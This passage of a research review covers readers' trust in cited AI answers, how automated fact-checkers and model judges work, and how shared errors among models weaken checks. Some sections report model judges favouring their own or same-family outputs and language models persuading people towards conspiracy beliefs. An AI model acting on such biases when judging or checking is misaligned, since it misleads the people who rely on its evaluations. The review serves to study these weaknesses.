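Cue A raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, so readers make no more correct decisions than before. It could still look useful in a test where most answers are right. If 180 of the 200 answers were right and readers accepted the same shares, cue A would raise correct decisions from 138 to 162, even though readers would accept 11 wrong answers instead of 8.

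### Valid, broken and random citations

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment that showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine search queries. Five queries were about policy disputes such as gun control, and the others were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines and climate change. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings, which ran from 1 to 7, to measure trust.

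Some participants saw the answers without references, and others saw the same text with clickable links. The links raised trust by 0.09 points. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also made a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust in these versions was 0.02 points lower, which could be due to chance. Participants spent longest on the first answer they saw, but a bad link made no measurable difference to their trust in that answer either.

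An effect of 0.09 on a seven-point scale is tiny. Popularity figures that the researchers had generated at random had a larger effect. Trust was 0.21 points lower when participants read that few users (5% to 35%) had found such answers helpful than when they read that most (65% to 95%) had.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that readers trusted ChatGPT's answers less when the citations were random than when they were valid. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were all valid for some participants and all random for others. The random citations were taken from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five did.

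The experiments' designs probably explain the difference. Ding and colleagues let participants choose the subject and see a citation's web address by hovering over it. A random citation under an answer about the moon might point to a page about tax, and people who got random citations got them on every cited answer, so they had more chances to become suspicious. In the experiment by Li and Aral, only one link in an answer was bad, and a broken link looks normal until somebody clicks it.

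The evidence from Ding and colleagues is weaker, though. Only 197 people saw any citations, and at least one statistical test treats repeated ratings by the same person as independent. The paper also concludes that even random citations raise trust, but its only direct comparison with uncited answers shows no significant difference and covers only random citations that participants had checked.

Neither experiment tested the most common citation fault in current systems, a working link to a page that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Claim 4 has this fault. It should be harder to spot than a random link, because the resident would have to read the council's report rather than just its web address.

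### Highlighting doubtful passages

Another group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers in which statements with valid references were highlighted in green, and claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online were highlighted in orange. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points.

Li and Aral's data don't quite support their conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Participants saw either orange alone or both colours, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together hardly changed it.

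Some of that lost trust was justified, since the orange claims were disputed. But participants rated whole answers, so we can't tell whether they doubted the right sentences. The warnings didn't prompt them to look more closely either. They spent about five seconds less on each answer with highlighting, and six seconds more on each answer with links.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

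Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured people's decisions as well as their impressions. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with sources, and some with an explanation, meaning supporting details rather than an account of how the model worked.

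| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made readers more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, somewhat like cue A. Sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction. The sources' effect on right answers may be due to chance, but it clearly differed from their effect on wrong answers.

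Even the best result looks poor compared with the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing, partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative than the accuracy levels. The sources were also better than many that readers meet in practice, since they were all real and relevant and mostly accurate.

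Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. This suggests that visible contradictions help some readers reject wrong answers. But the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

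In a smaller study by the same team, sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) report a more favourable result for explanations. They asked people to pick the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. People were more likely to pick the better one when given information about the answers' sources, factual grounding or coverage of the subject, though clarity and prior knowledge also influenced their choices. The resident has only one answer to judge, which may be harder than choosing between two.

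### AI verdicts on news headlines

A verdict such as "false" is a more direct cue than a link. In an experiment published in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which did not generally make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. The model's poor performance on true headlines may explain why. It identified 90% of the false headlines but mislabelled 20% of the true ones and was unsure about another 65%, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data.

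He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested the same idea with a much better model. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 with web search, and rated it again. The chatbots' verdicts were right for 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true.

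The table shows the average change in trust, with the first study before the slash and the second after it:

| | Chatbot said "true" | Chatbot said "false" | Chatbot said "unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.96 / −1.02 | −0.63 / +0.19 |
| False headline | +0.45 / +0.27 | −0.78 / −0.85 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

People mostly followed the chatbots' verdicts on headlines. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. People were more resistant when a chatbot called a false headline true, but they still trusted the headline more than before. The chatbots helped overall because they were usually right.

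This may also explain the disappointing result from 2024. ChatGPT 3.5 was right about 15% of true headlines, wrong about 20% and unsure about 65%. If people had reacted as they did in the first study by He and colleagues, the average change in trust in a true headline would have been

0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 − 0.65 × 0.63 = −0.46

The reactions from the second study would have made the change +0.08. A chatbot that was right 85% of the time and wrong 15% would have raised trust by 0.65 or 0.77. The comparison is rough because the headlines and format also differed, but it suggests that better models can make a useless cue a good one even if readers become no more discerning.

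But the experiment probably makes AI fact-checkers look better than they are. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the chatbots were told to cite such sites where possible, so the chatbots could often look up a professional's verdict. Participants also had to talk to the chatbot before rating the headlines again. No comparison group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from people giving the response they thought the researchers wanted.

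He and colleagues had expected politics to matter more. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, yet people followed both. Political distance from the chatbot mattered mainly when a true headline was also far from the participant's own views, in which case trust rose less.

The same persuasive power can do harm. He and colleagues cite preliminary work by Costello and colleagues in which language models were as good at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. The benefits may also not outlast the conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it.

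### How often readers open links

People rarely click the sources cited in AI search summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

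The 1% may be slightly too low. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* explains that the team counted only the first three links in each Overview. They also reran the searches in April to see which produced an Overview, and some pages may have changed by then.

People who search for different things may see different pages, so these figures don't prove that Overviews reduce clicking. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides better evidence from a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in early 2026. A browser extension hid Overviews from some of them for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce an Overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on unpaid results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when it didn't, so Overviews reduced these clicks by 38%. People who lost the Overviews were no less satisfied with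 their searches.

People check citations more often when researchers ask them to judge answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants hovered over a citation for 9.8% of cited answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened at least one source in 26% of cases where sources were available, but 189 of the 308 never opened any. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. The students were still mostly very satisfied with the answers.

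People seem to report more clicking than researchers observe. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. This is the share of users who say they ever click through, not the share of answers they check.

Readers may have good reason to click few links, because many searches are trivial and a reader may already know enough to judge the answer. But links can reassure people who don't open them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make people feel they needed to check them. When participants did check, they often went to the same sources as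 Copilot, which wouldn't expose an error like claim 7.

### What better designs cost

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. They still accepted the other 63% of the wrong answers. When Theta was right, the rates of correct answers were 82% and 75%. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

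Warnings save time but can lead to under-reliance. For instance, orange highlighting on claim 7 might make the resident doubt the whole answer. Pointing out contradictions may cause less under-reliance, but Kim and colleagues couldn't measure its effect on right answers because none of their right answers contained contradictions.

Some designs give readers evidence that is easier to use. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that show the steps of the analysis behind a claim about data. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate, the pattern of cue B. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the code.

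*Beyond AI advice* favours collecting a person's judgment and the AI system's separately, then combining them. The person can't be swayed by a verdict they haven't seen, but they also have to judge the claim without help.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) lets readers expand a citation in stages, first to an excerpt and then to evidence in the sources that the excerpt cites. If a web page with the 8 mph figure credits the article the figure came from, the second stage could lead readers to that article. In a laboratory study, participants who used this design to revise AI-written claims produced substantially better revisions than people who could chat with an AI system about the papers, with about as much effort. Revising a claim is closer to what the resident needs than accepting or rejecting it, because a revision can add the missing traffic figure.

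## Automated fact-checking, step by step

Readers open few of the links that AI systems give them, so it makes sense to let software do the checking. Most automatic fact-checkers follow the same basic routine, though some merge steps or take them in a different order:

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The answer | Single claims | A claim changes meaning or goes missing |
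| Make stand-alone | A claim and the text around it | A claim that makes sense by itself | "He" or "this" remains unclear |
| Select | All the claims | Those worth checking | The filter drops an important claim |
| Retrieve | A claim | Passages about it | The search misses the decisive page |
| Give a verdict | A claim and its evidence | Supported, refuted or not enough information | The checker accepts a false claim |
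| Combine | All the verdicts | A score | The score hides which claims failed |

Two early systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), set the pattern for automated fact-checking. FActScore splits AI-written biographies into short statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. SAFE extends this to other subjects and searches Google for evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, VeriScore, which tries to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. In all three systems, a language model performs most of the steps other than the search.

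### Splitting the text

One sentence can contain several claims that need separate evidence. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that mentions both Albert Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity and his Nobel Prize 16 years later. The paper's system splits the sentence in two at "and".

Fact-checking systems differ widely in how finely they split answers into claims. Wang, Du and colleagues (*ElementCheck*, 2026) ran several systems on the same answers, which averaged 465 words. FastFact, a newer and cheaper system, extracted 17 claims per answer, while VeriScore extracted 34 and SAFE 94.

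*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for splitting text into claims by the accuracy of the final verdicts. It used balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported material, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. The finest method averaged 23 claims per text and scored 64%. The coarsest averaged fewer than two and scored 65%, though it also used a different model for the verdicts. Methods that averaged about eight claims scored 69% to 71%.

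Splitting answers very finely produced duplicates and trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", while splitting them very coarsely hid errors. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, the coarsest method recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, probably because a search on a whole answer rarely finds evidence against one detail.

Splitting is also inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a splitter can turn a false statement into a true one, which then counts in the answer's favour. If a splitter shortened claim 4 of the 20 mph answer to "a council report covers the first year", it would omit the false figure and the claim would pass.

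### Making claims stand alone and choosing among them

After the split, the second half of the Einstein sentence reads "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". Nobody could check that without knowing who "He" is, so Tran and colleagues' system replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name. Many cases are harder. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 benchmarks for fact-checkers and had a language model discard any that were unclear or could not be checked on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." The model discarded about 42% of them.

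Developers could instead show the checker the whole answer along with the claim, but this can make it accept too many claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on claims from AI answers to questions about misinformation on Japanese social media. Given a claim and the decisive passage, the open model LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported. When also given the question and the full answer, it labelled 93% as supported, despite instructions to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claim. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

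The selection step removes opinions, instructions and other text that evidence can't confirm or refute. Some systems also drop claims that have little to do with the question, but they often remove relevant claims by mistake. In a manual review by Amatya and colleagues, a relevance filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

Other claims never receive a verdict. Wang and colleagues found that, on average, between 44% and 96% of checkable sentences ended up with one, depending on the system and the model running it. Some verdicts may be missing because it is difficult to match claims back to sentences.

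Most of the claims that get a verdict are side details. In the answers that Niwa and colleagues studied, 25% of claims directly answered the question and 65% gave supplementary information. All six models were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the direct answers than on the supplementary claims. Sonnet 5, for example, was right about 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims. In the 20 mph example, the direct answer is that the limit cut road injuries. If the splitter extracted only the ten supporting claims, that answer would never be checked.

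### Finding evidence

Older systems search separately for each claim. One of them, SAFE, made an average of 107 searches per answer in tests by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*EAVer*, 2026). Their system groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low and reuses the results, so it makes about three searches per answer.

Changing the source of evidence can greatly change the result. Amatya and colleagues checked AI-written biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Many of the remaining claims may still be true, but a true claim with no evidence is scored the same as a false one.

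A checker also has to find the relevant part of a page. Niwa and colleagues gave models either the decisive passage, a long extract containing it, or short extracts from up to ten pages. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score out of 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight. GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 with the passage, 0.72 with the long extract and 0.71 with the short extracts. The small open model Llama-3.1-Swallow scored 0.68, 0.58 and 0.52, so it had trouble both reading the long extract and choosing among pages.

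More evidence doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini ten search snippets to check each sentence against, it caught 16% of the unsupported sentences, compared with 11% when they gave it twenty. Searching again for the parts of a sentence that remained uncertain raised the share caught to 52%, but the share of supported sentences wrongly rejected also rose, from 5% to 11%.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) also tested 399 complex rumours about breaking news and found that splitting a rumour into parts helped when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole rumour, splitting brought no benefit and often did harm. A wrong verdict on one part also damaged the final verdict more than an admission of uncertainty did.

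### Giving a verdict

A checker can reject a supported claim or accept an unsupported one. The second error is usually worse for readers, who will think that somebody has confirmed the claim. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens, using AI answers whose claims people had labelled. SAFE accepted 66% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and FActScore 47%. The two best systems, VeriFastScore and EAVer, accepted 36%. The researchers matched each system's claims to the human list by similarity of wording, so they may have left out some claims that a system had reworded.

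VeriScore looks much more cautious in a review by Amatya and colleagues, in which two people labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The two tests used different answers, and VeriScore can run on different models, so its error rate in one setting is a poor predictor of its error rate in another.

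### How the losses multiply

A checker catches a false claim only if every step works. Suppose, using invented figures, that the splitter extracts 90% of the false claims, the search finds evidence for 85% of those, and the verdict is right on 90% of the claims with evidence. The detection rate, or the share of false claims that the checker catches, is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.69

The checker therefore misses nearly a third of the false claims, even though each step looks fairly reliable. If it rejected every claim for which the search finds nothing, it would catch 82% of the false claims, but it would also reject many true ones.

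The invented figures in this example are probably optimistic. Retrieval and verdict together catch 77% of the extracted false claims, while the best systems in the test by Zheng and colleagues caught 64%.

### The factual precision score

The usual way to combine the verdicts is

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Eight of the ten claims in the 20 mph answer are true, so a perfect checker would report a precision of 80%. But the score for the same answer depends on how the system splits the text. Suppose it divides claim 4 into three: the council published a report, the report covers the first year, and it found 21% fewer injuries. Suppose it also divides claims 1, 5 and 6 into two true claims each. Then 13 of the 15 claims are true, and precision is 87%. If the system instead groups the ten claims into five pairs and counts a pair as false when either claim is false, precision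 is 60%.

Answers can also score high on precision because they are very short or padded with irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with several published methods for improving factual accuracy. With one method, the model had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote a single brief sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Among the methods that produced long answers, about two-fifths of the answers contained supported but irrelevant claims. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

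To penalise very short answers, researchers often add a score that they call recall:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

K is a typical number of claims for that kind of question. This measures how much an answer contains, even if it leaves out what matters. If K is 8, the 20 mph answer gets the maximum recall score even though it doesn't mention traffic.

Given the 20 mph answer, a real checker would probably open the council's report for claim 4, find 12% fewer collisions and return "refuted". For claim 7, it would find several pages that repeat the 8 mph error and return "supported". It would also accept the eight true claims and report a precision of 9 out of 10. No step checks for omissions, so the fall in traffic would not affect the score. The resident would see 90% on an answer whose main conclusion has very little support.

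*Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that automatic checkers misestimate the accuracy of different AI systems inconsistently, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate system. If checkers always overstated precision by ten points, people could still use the scores to compare systems.

### Checking without outside evidence

Some methods skip retrieval and look for disagreement among a model's own answers. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, asks the model the same question several more times and measures how well the new answers agree with the first. Semantic entropy sorts repeated answers into groups with the same meaning and computes

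entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai form three groups, so the entropy is 1.1. Three matching dates would form one group, with an entropy of 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

This works well when guesses vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy with four open models on trivia and science questions. The score is the chance that a method rates a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so random ratings would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on wrong answers that changed between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on wrong answers that a model had given 16 times in a row.

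The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because an answer that never changes has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little and so look more doubtful. The effect of model size is more worrying. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, so these methods may miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

Asking the resident's assistant the same question ten times might expose the error in claim 4, if the swapped digits were a slip that doesn't recur. The assistant would probably give 8 mph every time, though, because the web pages agree on that figure. A second model might expose a mistake that the first always repeats, unless it makes the same one.

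### Accuracy on benchmarks

Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the task. The table compares one result each from Niwa and colleagues and Wang and colleagues with two from *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which tested its checker on the older benchmarks FEVER and SciFact-Open:

| Material | What the checker must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims written for testing (FEVER) | Search Wikipedia and judge | 95.2% accuracy |
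| Scientific claims (SciFact-Open) | Search 2,064 abstracts and judge | 87.3% accuracy |
| Claims from AI answers in Japanese | Read an extract from the right page and judge | 74.6% accuracy |
| Sentences from AI answers | Search the web and judge | 70.4% balanced accuracy |

The Japanese test is harder in one respect, because it separates "refuted" from "not enough information", while the other three merge them. The two tests on AI answers are closer to what the resident needs, and on those the best checkers are wrong about a quarter of the time or more. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 74.6%, is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so current checkers may do somewhat better.

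Some apparent mistakes by checkers are errors in the test labels. Seo and colleagues re-examined 1,749 test examples and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. One example depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 76 to 86 out of 100, and that of OpenAI's o1 from 73 to 85. The score of MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, rose only from 73 to 81, and its rank fell from second to fifth.

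The cleaned scores may overstate the large models' accuracy, though. People reviewed an example only if at least one of four language models disagreed with its label and three model judges approved of the reasoning. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with therefore stayed in the test.

People often disagree about labels too. In the review by Amatya and colleagues, the two people agreed on 78% of the claims, while VeriScore matched their final consensus on 84%. A checker that scored much higher on such claims might just be reproducing one group's way of settling doubtful cases.

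Even specialists can produce poor labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The team included hidden test claims with known answers, about four-fifths of which contained planted errors. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, a lower score than they might have got by rejecting every one. They then reviewed evidence from AI checkers that disagreed with the existing labels, and after four rounds they judged 90.9% correctly.

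On the resulting benchmark, the team's checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. Their checker reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details. But AI checkers helped shape the benchmark's labels, so the comparison may favour checkers that work in a similar way.

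## Checks by the same model, another model and independent tools

A checker can't flag a mistake it would also make, so a second assistant might well confirm the 8 mph figure. A check's value therefore depends on how many of the model's errors the checker shares and how many of the others it catches.

### The error left after checking

Let e be the share of claims that are false, s the share of those errors that the checker shares, and d its detection rate on the errors it doesn't share. The checker misses every shared error and a fraction 1 − d of the rest, so the share of false claims left after one check is

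e × (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

Suppose 10 claims in 100 are false, and the checker shares half of these errors and catches 80% of the others. It misses the five shared errors and one of the other five, which leaves six. A second check of the same kind misses the five shared errors again and has an 80% chance of catching the remaining one, which leaves 5.2 errors on average.

| | Checker shares half the errors | Checker shares none |
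|---|---|---|
| After one check | 6% | 2% |
| After two checks | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| After many checks | 5% | 0% |

Testing a checker once can hide this difference. The checker that shares half the errors catches 40% of them overall, and a checker that shares none but finds only 40% of them (s = 0, d = 40%) has the same overall rate. Both leave an error rate of 6% after one check. A second check lowers it to 3.6% for the checker that shares no errors, but only to 5.2% for the one that shares half. A developer who knows only the overall detection rate can't tell whether a repeat check is worthwhile.

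The formula assumes that somebody correctly fixes every error the checker flags and that the checker never turns a true claim into a false one. The figures for two checks also assume that each check misses unshared errors independently, which is optimistic because an error that got past one check is probably harder to spot than average. On the other hand, the figures assume that both checks share the same errors, which may not be true if different models do the checking. If the second checker shared half of the errors, chosen independently of the first checker's half, two checks would leave 3.6% instead of 5.2%.

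### A model checking its own work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error more readily when it seems to come from somebody else. The experiment planted the same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected the user but let the error stand in its own text. Across 14 open models, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, where

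blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

At that rate, a model that fixed 80% of the errors attributed to the user would fix only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to fix their errors.

This suggests that the resident should paste the answer into a new conversation before asking for a check. But the planted errors were mostly ones that the models could recognise. When Tsui attributed to the user errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models fixed only 4% to 11% of them. A new conversation helps the model catch errors it can recognise, but it doesn't supply facts that the model lacks. The 14 models were open models not trained to reason step by step, so newer assistants may do better.

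A model that agrees with its own work isn't necessarily more reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something and then judge it. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve the new question. The models that agreed with themselves most also reproduced the most medical mistakes from a physician-validated set. Ten models are too few to establish why, but a useful check has to disagree with the original answer whenever that answer is wrong.

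### When different models make the same mistake

A checking model from another company may miss an error because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 of them, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

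Models from the same company or with the same underlying design overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even after the team accounted for those similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The 60% figure is not s. It counts only questions that both models get wrong, whereas s covers all the errors of the model under review, including those the checker would get right. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy and a model with 70% accuracy each answer 100 questions:

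| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 15 | 15, of which 9 have the same wrong answer |

The two models give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 questions that both get wrong, or 60%. But the model makes 30 errors in all, and the judge shares only those 9, so s is 30%. On the other six questions that both get wrong, the judge would reject the model's answer and prefer a different wrong one.

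There are other reasons not to use 60% in the formula. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others and may well tempt people too. The models also answered from memory, while a fact-checker can look things up.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Developers often ask several models to vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth with

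effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with unrelated errors give nine votes, and nine judges with identical errors give one. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which works out at 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 2.6.

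The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right in 91% of cases, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. The same confirmation from nine assistants is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations would be.

These figures may overstate the problem, because an answer counted as right only if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, also estimated that 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, though its panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same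 model family and 0.34 between families, so switching to a different family helped more than rewording the instructions.

### Model judges and their biases

Shared errors also distort the scores that models give one another. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a developer uses the judge's answers as the answer key. The model gets credit for the 65 questions that both answered correctly and the 9 on which both gave the same wrong answer, but loses credit for the five that only it answered correctly. It therefore scores 74% instead of 70%. Kim and colleagues found similar inflation when judges scored models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. For models more accurate than the judge, the scores were too low.

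This is a reason to be cautious about the citation scores and other results graded by a model. Comparing some of the judge's verdicts with known answers helps, but the comparison has to cover each model under test, since the judge may favour some over others.

Many researchers also worry about self-preference, the tendency of a judge to choose its own answers. But a judge may choose its own answer because it is better, or choose a worse one because the question is too hard and it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these possibilities by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses both equally often, authorship doesn't explain its choice.

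On one reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of winning on average, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When the team reproduced four earlier studies, only about half of the findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Some of the bias was real, though. On a test of general helpfulness, two larger Qwen 2.5 models favoured their own inferior answers by 9 and 12 points, while three small ones showed no such bias.

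Labels themselves can bias judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer and found no self-preference when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. Judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Removing the labels is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly.

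Judging is hardest when no answer key exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the team estimates that other researchers would agree on 77%. The other models scored as low as 41%, and most were indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

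Part of the failure is unrelated to research expertise. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. The researchers' labels are only preferences, and Baig and colleagues kept pairs on which a researcher felt strongly after discussing them with a colleague. Before that filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

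Deciding whether an answer omits something important also takes judgment of this kind. A model asked whether the 20 mph answer is good might focus on how directly it addresses the resident's question and overlook traffic.

### Evidence that a second model helps

Other results suggest that models' errors differ enough for a second opinion to be useful. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check whether research reports and records of coding work met specific criteria. The errors of the three leading models they compared overlapped by an average of only 16% on the research reports and 21% on the coding work. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding criteria and sometimes required optional steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

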